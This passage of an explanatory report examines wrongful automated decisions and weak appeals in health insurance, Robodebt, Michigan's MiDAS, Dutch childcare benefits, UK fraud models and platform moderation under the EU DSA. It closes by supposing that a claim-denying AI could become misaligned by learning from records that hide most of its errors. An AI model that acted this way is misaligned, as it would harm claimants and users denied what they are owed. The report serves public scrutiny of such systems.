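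The contrast is much greater for bills. Insurers overturned 258,524 of 56.2 million payment denials on appeal in 2018, less than 0.5%, while the audit found that 18% of denied bills should have been paid. Part of this gap may arise because doctors in an insurer's network challenge unpaid bills through the insurer's own dispute process, and those disputes may not be counted as appeals. Even so, the comparison suggests that a low number of reversals does not mean few denials are wrong.

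An overall error rate of 13 percent doesn't show that nH Predict is reliable either. The sample covered many insurers and all kinds of treatment, and stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities were prominent among the care insurers had wrongly refused, so the error rate for those stays, or for one company's handling of them, could be well above the average. The audit is also dated. Insurers denied 5 percent of prior authorization requests in 2018 and 7.7 percent in 2024, and their use of AI has since become an issue for regulators. The inspector general's two reports from June 2026 cover more recent decisions, but their overturn rates have the same selection problem as other overturn rates.

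### Automated and human denials

None of these figures separates automated denials from human ones. Marketplace insurers report the reason for a denial but not who or what made the decision, and Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for each contract with the government. The published data therefore cannot show whether a rise in the overturn rate comes from worse software, hurried doctors or better-prepared appeals.

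The 2022 audit comes closest to measuring how often automated denials are wrong, because the investigators asked why each mistake happened. They traced most of the mistaken payment denials in the sample to staff errors, such as overlooking a document, and to faulty programming. In one case, an insurer's system selected the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the network and the insurer refused to pay $108. The company discovered the fault only after the inspector general requested the file, and said the same fault might have affected 163 other bills. The audit's findings on causes don't provide an error rate for automated decisions, because calculating one would require knowing how many denials the software issued correctly.

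A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. These counts would supply a missing denominator, but someone would still have to check random samples of both automated and human denials against the rules.

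## Government benefits and the shifted burden of proof

An insurer that refuses a claim keeps money it has not yet paid out. A welfare agency can do the same, but it can also demand money back, sometimes years after the recipient spent it. It usually starts by comparing the income people reported with records from employers or the tax office. When the figures differ, the agency asks the recipient to explain. If it gets no satisfactory answer, it records a debt or a finding of fraud and begins to collect.

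The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and it normally falls on whoever claims the money. An agency that treats a mismatch between two databases as a debt shifts the burden to the recipient, who must show that they owe nothing. But the records can differ because an employer reported late or because they cover different periods. A recipient's failure to reply also proves little, since the agency's letter may have gone to an old address.

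Ignoring a government debt notice is also riskier than ignoring a health insurance denial. The patient goes without a payment, but the government can take part of a person's future benefits, tax refund or wages, often before any hearing.

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia used this process on hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Kyrou (2024), the judge who headed the federal appeals tribunal, explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the government had matched welfare and tax data before. Under the older method, a compliance officer picked out the files most likely to contain an overpayment and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the government dropped that review, gave people an income figure and left them to contradict it.

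The figure was often wrong because Australian benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight, while the tax office held totals for longer periods. The department assumed that people had earned the money evenly. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts*, the department added up a person's yearly income from every employer they had worked for while on benefits, then multiplied the total by the share of the year they had spent on benefits.

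Suppose a café worker earns $100 a fortnight for half the year and receives the full benefit. She then gets more shifts, earns $1,100 a fortnight for the other half and claims nothing. Her income for the year is $15,600. The formula assigns half of it, $7,800, to her thirteen fortnights on benefits, or $600 each. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by $250 each fortnight.

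| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $100 | $600 |
| Reduction in each payment | $0 | $250 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $3,250 |

The department also added a "recovery fee" of 10 percent, so this worker would owe $3,575 despite having reported every dollar correctly.

Averaging would have been harmless if recipients had steady earnings, but few did. Among people who earned anything while on benefits, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments and about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment payment had a stable income over the year, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy site, called the resulting debts nearly always entirely false or greatly inflated. The income data don't quite establish that, because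 a recipient could have been overpaid even if averaging got every fortnight's income wrong. When the department later recalculated some of the debts properly, it found that some of these recipients had owed at least as much as it had taken from them.

To disprove a debt, people needed payslips that could date back to 2010. Community Legal Centres Australia points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department could have required employers to supply them. Some recipients could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress. The department took repayments out of continuing benefits, seized tax refunds and sent private debt collectors after people who didn't reply.

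According to the Federal Court judgment by Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,070, and nearly nine in ten people paid at least some of what was claimed.

### Why tribunal losses did not stop it

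Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department, and those who disputed averaging there usually won. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted the method in about 114. That is roughly one tribunal decision for every 800 people affected.

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave one of the clearest rulings, holding that averaging was unlawful. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge his decision, yet the department kept using the method on other people and did not tell the tribunal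 about his ruling in later cases.

It could do this because a first-tier decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its reasons, so other recipients could not learn that someone had won on the same argument. A second-tier decision would usually have been public, and from there a dispute could reach the Federal Court, whose ruling would have bound the department. But a recipient who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to. Some of the 114 or so who lost could have appealed, but they would have faced the department's lawyers at an adversarial hearing.

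Officials understood the risk of a public ruling. Kyrou recounts that in May 2018 one official recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Goulburn Post reported that another official had worried in an email that leaving such a ruling unappealed would "open up Pandora's box".

The government had a financial reason to stay quiet. If the 431 debts were of average size, writing them all off cost it about A$1.8 million, a thousandth of the total it was claiming. Galanter had described repeat players who give up individual cases to avoid a bad precedent, and Robodebt is close to a pure example, although the department also reasoned internally that the tribunal's members disagreed with one another. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that it could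 not base a debt on averaging alone.

### The Royal Commission and the compensation

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The government expected the wider welfare package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the measure that became Robodebt.

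The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The commission also found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, well over two years before it ended, and that nobody had told the head of the department about the adverse tribunal rulings. Its 57 recommendations included a system for bringing significant rulings to senior officials' attention and a pause in collection while someone disputes a debt.

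The government had already agreed to refund the money and, in 2021, to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. Documents that emerged through the Royal Commission then supported the more serious allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without supplying evidence, or submit proof of their losses and perhaps receive much more. The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual claims by July 2028.

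The first settlement paid people without requiring them to register, but the second requires it. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 of the 433,000 had registered. One objector to the settlement argued that many of those who hadn't were too disadvantaged to realize they had to. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

The settlement also pays nothing to people who answered the first letter with their own income information and received a debt calculated from it. Some of them may have found the old documents, sent them in and still received a wrong bill. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a second unlawful practice, income apportionment, in which officials spread the earnings on a payslip across benefit fortnights that didn't line up with the pay period. It probably affected many Robodebt cases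 in which recipients had supplied payslips.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem at almost the same time. Between 2013 and 2015, its $52 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), automatically accused tens of thousands of people of taking improper payments, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). Employers report wages by the quarter, but unemployment benefits depend on weekly earnings. People who sued in federal court said MiDAS spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. Someone who found a job in the last month of a quarter could then appear to have hidden income during the first two.

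Fraud requires intent, which wage records can't establish. According to the lawsuit, MiDAS based its findings of intent on a multiple-choice questionnaire that people had ten days to return. If someone gave the wrong answer or didn't respond, the state recorded them as having committed fraud without any employee looking at the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refund, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

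When Michigan found fraud, it could demand repayment plus a fine of four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a bill for $5,000 before interest. A wrongful fraud finding could therefore bring the state five times the disputed sum, if it managed to collect, while an insurer that wrongly denies a claim can gain at most the value of the claim.

The agency later reviewed its own findings. It found no fraud in 93 percent of a first batch of about 22,000 that the computer had made alone, which matches the error rate "as high as 93%" in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The share fell to about 85 percent once the agency had reviewed all of the roughly 40,000 automated findings. It was 44 percent among some 22,600 findings in which staff were involved. These numbers are better evidence than the overturn rates in health insurance, because the agency rechecked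 cases whether or not anyone had appealed. Staff involvement seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the error rate was still high even with staff involved.

Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the seizures (State of Michigan, 2022), and a court gave final approval in January 2024. The state's supreme court had already ruled that the plaintiffs could receive monetary compensation, but Michigan Public (2022) reported that many of the wrongly accused would not qualify for the settlement. Only those who first lost money on or after March 9, 2015 were eligible, because people had only six months under state law to bring a claim. The lawyers identified about 8,100 eligible people, roughly one in five of those the computer had accused. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System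 Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Recipients in Australia who appealed usually won, but Dutch parents who went to court over childcare benefits mostly lost because the judges accepted the rule that had ruined them financially.

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance toward childcare, and parents cover the rest. For years the tax office took an "all or nothing" approach to errors. A parent who could not document €200 of a year's costs might have to return the whole allowance, which could exceed €10,000. The authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of their ethnicity or nationality, made them repay everything at once, and cut off their future benefits, according to NL Times (2021).

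A parent in that position had little money for a lawyer, and a later inquiry recommended making legal aid more widely available. A better lawyer might not have been enough, because the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its disastrous consequences were known (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). The court changed course in October 2019 and apologized to parents in 2021. An earlier parliamentary inquiry had found that the finance ministry ran the benefit as a "mass process" and rarely looked at individual situations, even when a mistake was purely administrative (DutchNews.nl, 2020). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

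The tax office's record in court before 2019 made it look nearly always right. A low overturn rate can mean that an agency's decisions are correct or that the reviewers share its mistake.

The compensation process has produced new disputes. By September 2024 parents had filed about 12,000 objections, and the agency had settled only 3,600. It then proposed €5,000 payments to clear the backlog, and parents, lawyers and academics criticized the proposal, according to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024).

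### Old software and a real problem

None of these scandals depended on modern AI. Robodebt divided a year's income into equal parts, and MiDAS applied rules that programmers had written. The Dutch tax office did use a risk model trained on past cases to choose which applications to check, but the all-or-nothing rule was an interpretation of the law that officials and judges applied themselves. These cases are evidence of the harm that can result when accusations are easy to make and expensive to contest, but they provide little evidence about how accurate today's models are.

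The agencies were also trying to solve a real problem. Two years before MiDAS began accusing people, Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported the state auditor general's estimate that mistakes and fraud at the office had cost $260 million as claims surged during the recession. Losses were far larger during the pandemic. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion in improper unemployment payments, audit says* describes an overwhelmed agency that paid $39 billion to 3.5 million residents, at least a tenth of it improperly, and will probably never recover most of the improper payments. Staff could not have checked that many claims by hand without delaying money that people urgently needed.

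By then MiDAS, which had accused innocent people of fraud in 2014, was missing much of the actual fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that nobody had programmed the system to decide many kinds of fraud specific to pandemic benefits, such as false eligibility documents, so it could not impose penalties for them.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25, or 3.3 percent of its benefit spending, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. The National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, concludes in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that preventing overpayments is better value than recovering them later. Prevention is often kinder too, since it spares people a demand for money they have already spent. But it means checking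 claims before payment, when a false alarm delays money to someone who may have none.

### What agencies use now

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used machine learning to help detect benefit fraud since the early 2020s. People who apply for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those on low incomes, can request an advance to cover bills until their first payment arrives. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier, trained on past cases, that scores these requests for fraud risk before DWP pays them. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a caseworker reviews each flagged request, and the model makes no decisions itself.

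This arrangement is much safer than Robodebt, because a high score only triggers a review and a person has to find a reason to refuse. Claimants still have to wait during the review. DWP credits the model with saving £4.4 million and with finding high-risk claims three times as effectively as manual sampling. Even at that ratio, most of the people flagged could be honest. If 5 percent of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent and the model raised the share to 15 percent, 85 of every 100 people it flagged would be waiting for money they had honestly requested.

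Those people may not be a random group. DWP's internal analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment. In its published fairness assessment, DWP also weighs the safeguards, the effect on how quickly people receive advances, and the program's scale (1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25), and concludes that the model is a reasonable and proportionate control. The model was still in use in April 2026, when Trendall (2026) examined its operation and financial return in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

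A much larger automated check is about to begin in the United States. From January 1, 2027, 43 states must apply a work requirement to many adults on Medicaid, according to KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements* explains that people aged 19 to 64 will need 80 hours a month of work, education or community service unless they are exempt, for example because they are pregnant or disabled.

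Here the rules put the first burden on the state, which must search electronic records, such as employment data and medical claims, before asking anyone for information, according to the National Law Review. The federal government is building an online service called Emmy to help states do this, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicaid Work Rules*. Someone with a regular payroll job may never have to fill in a form.

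Existing records won't always show whether someone meets the requirement. Employers generally report wages to states quarterly, and a quarterly total can't by itself show whether someone worked 80 hours in each month. A person who cleans houses for cash may not appear in the records at all. States must notify people who seem not to comply, and those people then have to show that they worked or qualify for an exemption. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that enrollees may generally rely on their own declaration only once during a continuous period of coverage, and must supply documents after that. According to KFF, most adults on Medicaid already work or face barriers to working. Many of those who receive notices will therefore probably meet the requirement or be exempt. No one yet knows how many of them will lose coverage because they couldn't prove it.

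### Appeals over British disability benefits

British disability benefits have unusually complete appeal statistics. One of these benefits, Personal Independence Payment (PIP), helps with the extra costs of a long-term disability. A health professional assesses the claimant and a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides the claim, so the statistics also show how an appeals system performs when people make the decisions.

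DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks 3.6 million initial decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025, of which 54 percent granted the benefit. A claimant who disagrees must first ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", an internal appeal. Claimants did so after 20 percent of decisions, and DWP changed the award in 16 percent of the completed cases. Claimants appealed 7 percent of all initial decisions to an independent tribunal. DWP conceded 19 percent of those appeals before the hearing, and claimants won 65 percent of the cases that a tribunal decided at a hearing. Tribunal hearings overturned 3 percent of all initial decisions.

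The 7 percent figure understates how often dissatisfied people appeal, because it includes full awards that nobody would contest. But even if every appeal had come from someone DWP refused outright, only about 15 percent of refusals would have reached the tribunal. Many people stop after the reconsideration. At most about 40 percent of those whose award stayed the same went on to appeal, despite the good odds at a hearing. Those who stopped may have had weaker cases or taken a second refusal as final.

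Appeals also take longer than they used to. The tribunal that hears benefit disputes received 46,000 new cases from April to June 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, and closed 31,000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The closed cases had taken 37 weeks on average, and about 129,000 cases were still open at the end of June. The ministry does not say whether AI contributed to the rise, but judges in Germany's social courts are already seeing AI-drafted cases. Claimants' success rate has held steady so far, at 67 percent for PIP hearings.

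In 2019 DWP staff took on more of the work of gathering evidence by contacting claimants, where appropriate, during the reconsideration to ask for further evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 percent in January to 39 percent in December. There was no control group, but the rise suggests that some earlier refusals had stood because nobody at the department had asked the claimant for the missing information.

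## Social media removals and user appeals

Automated moderation saves a social media platform the wages of people who would otherwise read the posts, but it also removes some posts wrongly. Unlike an insurer or a welfare agency that wrongly denies a claim, the platform doesn't keep money it owed to someone, and it may lose a little advertising revenue. Many wrongful removals also matter little to the user, who can write another comment or post a different photo.

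Camille Hanson runs an English-teaching business with her husband through Facebook and Instagram accounts that had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta, which owns both platforms, notified her that it had marked the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report.

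### From score to appeal

A moderation decision often begins with a classifier, like the one DWP uses on benefit advances, which scores how likely a post or account is to break a rule. If the score is above a threshold, software removes the post or bans the account without human review. The platform may send less certain cases to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone unless someone reports them. After a removal or ban, the platform notifies the user, who can usually appeal by pressing a button. Software or a reviewer then looks at the case again.

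The threshold for removing a post depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the platform. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *H* the cost to the platform of leaving a violating post up, and *L* the cost to the platform of removing an innocent one. Removing the post costs less on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *H*). If a wrongful removal costs nine times as much as a missed violation, the platform should remove posts that are more than 90 percent likely to break the rules. If it costs only four times as much, the threshold falls to 80 percent, and the software removes more innocent posts. Missed violations can bring fines and drive away advertisers. A wrongful removal mainly harms the user, and the platform may hardly notice it unless users complain or leave.

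Bans follow slightly different rules, which the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes. (Meta created and funds the board to review its moderation decisions.) Meta gives accounts strikes for violations and disables those that collect too many within a year. It can also disable an account immediately for one severe violation, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. If the software wrongly flags someone for posting such material, they can lose everything in the account through that one error.

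### A small error rate at platform volume

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025. Software made 93.8 percent of those removals, and TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of the automated ones were correct, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026). At that rate, about 2.5 million of the 105 million automated removals were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day.

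The automated share has since risen slightly, to 94.1 percent of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU by then, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

Unlike American health insurers, Meta publishes an error rate that doesn't depend on appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has removed and has people label each item again. The sample includes removals that nobody contested, so it avoids the selection effect that makes overturn rates hard to interpret. At the end of the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of removals on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

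Meta also says in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it wrongly removed less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced. Both figures can be true because most posts stay up. But users produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments a quarter, and one in 1,000 of every 100 billion is 100 million. A rate below one in 1,000 is therefore compatible with tens of millions of wrongful removals each quarter.

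These figures are Meta's own judgments of whether it followed its rules, and they cover most but not all of its enforcement. They measure content removals, so they don't provide an error rate for account bans. They also can't be compared with TikTok's 97.6 percent, which covers only automated removals in the EU.

An average also hides sudden failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a short time in late 2025. Error rates also vary by type of content. Meta removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam from Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so a high error rate on violent threats would barely affect the overall rate. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company therefore measures errors separately for each policy before adding them up.

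### Reasons and complaints under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users several ways to contest these decisions. Article 17 requires a platform that removes or restricts content to send the user a *statement of reasons* that identifies the rule it applied and explains how to challenge the decision. The European Commission has published anonymized statements in a searchable database since September 2023. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal, according to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

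Article 20 entitles users to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide these complaints by automation alone. Qualified staff must supervise the process, but the article sets no minimum level of scrutiny for each case. A reviewer could approve the software's answers as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed PxDx denials.

People use this right far more than any other appeals system in this field. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 percent of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* later analyzed the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

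Users file so many appeals partly because pressing a button takes far less effort than writing to an insurer. But an appeal made this way may contain no argument. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system doesn't let users explain their case or attach evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If so, whoever reviews the appeal may have only the information that led to the original mistake. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has improved its appeals process.

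The reversal rates are 9.6 percent at YouTube, 46.2 percent at TikTok and 93.5 percent at the online retailer SHEIN. They don't show which company is most accurate, because companies define a complaint differently and a dispute over a product listing has little in common with one over a video.

TikTok's figures are hard to reconcile. It received 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision in 46.2 percent of them, or about 7.1 million. That is nearly three times the 2.5 million wrongful automated removals implied by its accuracy figure for the same six months. Human moderators' errors could explain the gap only if about two-thirds of their removals were wrong. More likely, the complaints also concern suspended accounts and other restrictions, or TikTok counts errors differently in the two figures.

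Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently file obviously unfounded ones. Platforms imposed about 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of them. The published totals don't show how many of the complaints were actually unfounded.

### Outside dispute bodies

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. By June 2026 there were nine such bodies in eight EU countries, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Users pay nothing or a small fee, and the platform covers the cost of the procedure. Users who lose don't normally have to reimburse the platform unless they acted in bad faith.

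This makes the platform pay much of the cost of an appeal. In the simple model of wrongful denials, it raises the institution's cost of handling an appeal whether or not the user wins. The total is still small because few people use the procedure. Maynard counts 14,989 outside disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. If each dispute cost a platform €100 (an invented figure), the largest platforms would have paid about €1.5 million in total.

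Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the busiest of these bodies. It covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It issued about 10,300 decisions and sided with the user in 88 percent of them. But in 72 percent of all its decisions, it found for the user by default, without seeing the disputed content, because the platform had not supplied it within 30 days.

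When the center did review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Most of those cases concerned posts that a platform had refused to take down after someone reported them. The center sided less often with people whose own posts or accounts a platform had removed.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after reviewing content | Share overturned after review |
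|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The same body reviewed removals from all three platforms using the same procedure, so its results allow a fairer comparison than the platforms' own complaint figures. It overturned 55 percent of the Facebook removals it reviewed, 49 percent of those from TikTok and 47 percent of those from Instagram. The sample included only 83 TikTok cases, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

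The 35 percent figure for suspended accounts is less reliable because Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms told the center that they couldn't locate the material, or sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. If platforms were more likely to produce evidence when it supported the ban, the true share of wrongful suspensions would be higher than 35 percent.

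Maynard finds that 85.5 percent of outside disputes that reached a decision went against the platform, and asks whether stronger cases are more likely to get that far or internal reviewers are too generous to their employer. Either could be true, but defaults probably also inflate the figure, because a platform that fails to send the file can lose without anyone having judged its decision.

Winning a dispute often changes nothing, because the decisions aren't binding and platforms must only engage with the process in good faith. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracked how often complainants got what they wanted, either because the platform complied with a ruling in their favor or because it gave in early. Eder and colleagues report that the rate was 69 percent at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and fewer than 7 percent at Meta. Three civil society groups took more than 1,000 disputes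 over reported posts to Appeals Centre Europe and won 68 percent of them after review, but the center knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform complied.

Platforms have their own reason to distrust these bodies. Users can choose among the bodies competent to hear their case, so one that earns fees from each dispute could attract more business by gaining a reputation for favoring users. However, Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platform in nearly two-thirds of the account suspensions it reviewed, which suggests that this incentive alone doesn't determine its decisions. Users might have their own reason to be suspicious of it, because it started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Eder and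 colleagues write favorably about the system, but some of them work for User Rights, one of the dispute bodies.

Users also have to work out which disputes qualify. Of the 8,749 cases User Rights received in 2025, it rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside Article 21. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't handle disputes over hacked accounts or impersonation. Meta told the Hansons, who live in Portugal, that they couldn't request another review, but they could in principle have gone to an outside body.

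### Meta's retreat from automation, and its return

Meta acknowledged in January 2025 that it was removing too much content. It said it would rely less on automated systems to scan for violations and would concentrate on severe ones, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that scanning for every violation had caused "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). By August, Meta was reporting in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75 percent.

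Such a large fall within months suggests that many of the earlier mistakes resulted from how aggressively Meta had chosen to enforce its rules. Enforcing less also lets more violations through. Automated detection of bullying and harassment fell by 12 percent, partly because Meta had scaled it back where it produced many false positives, according to Social Media Today. Meta says violating content remained about as common as before in most categories. It measured more bullying on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 but attributed the rise largely to changes in how reviewers label samples.

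People harmed by missed violations may also face a burden. In the account-ban case that the Oversight Board decided in June 2026, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed the posts only after she complained to employees she knew, who had to escalate the matter twice. The board agreed with Meta's eventual decision to ban the user and pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

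Complaints about account bans accumulated while Meta was reporting fewer mistaken removals. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes over suspensions in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category, with more than 14,000 requests by March 2026. The Oversight Board received over 750 public comments on its case, mostly from people who said Meta had banned them wrongly or without a reason they could understand. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material.

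These accounts don't establish how many bans were wrongful, since people who deserved a ban may also complain, and Meta publishes no sampled error rate for bans. But the comments were consistent with complaints the board has received since 2020, and they described similar failures, with some people unable to appeal at all and others losing within moments of filing. The board has no authority to hear users' appeals of bans, and it could consider this ban only because Meta referred it.

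Meta has since returned to automation, announcing more advanced AI enforcement systems in March 2026. By June, roughly half of the requests for review went to large language models instead of people. The company aims to automate at least 90 percent of the work for some types of violation by the end of the year, as Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta says the new models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 percent more violations. It also says its older AI tools, not the new models, banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about.

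Even if the new models are more accurate, they could make appeals less useful. If a model and a human reviewer each misjudge 10 percent of innocent accounts, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of innocent users would lose both the original decision and the appeal. If the same model decides both times from the same information, it will mostly repeat its mistakes, and close to 10 percent could lose twice. The Oversight Board argued in its June decision that an appeal isn't effective if it runs through the same automated process with the same inputs. It recommended letting users explain themselves in writing and prioritizing human review in borderline cases. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to have humans review appeals and to disclose more about its bans.

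### When a correction comes too late

An insurer that loses an appeal can still pay the full bill months later, but a platform that restores a post can't restore the audience it would have had on the day. On October 17, 2026, the No Kings coalition was holding protests across the United States and encouraging people to vote early. Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, at the height of the events. Organizers said that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that administrators couldn't get into it for several hours after it reappeared. The account was restored extremely quickly by the standards of any appeals process, but too late for much of what the coalition wanted to post that afternoon. Meta first blamed unusually high activity on the account and the next day cited an AI tool that its security systems had detected.

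Outside review takes far longer, with Appeals Centre Europe averaging 65 days to reach a decision. A Czech photographer whose artistic nude disappeared from Facebook submitted a dispute in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. That delay may be tolerable for a photograph people will still want to see months later. But a post about an election or a weekend sale can lose all its value before anyone reads the appeal, so many users have little reason to file one.

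Meta can provide faster review under enough pressure. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused the company of restricting its posts. The electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or face a fine of about $98,000 a day. Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

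## Whether the imbalance is a form of AI misalignment

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people want from it. This usually happens because its designers specified its goal badly. A system that denies claims could also become misaligned by learning from a record that leaves out most of its mistakes.

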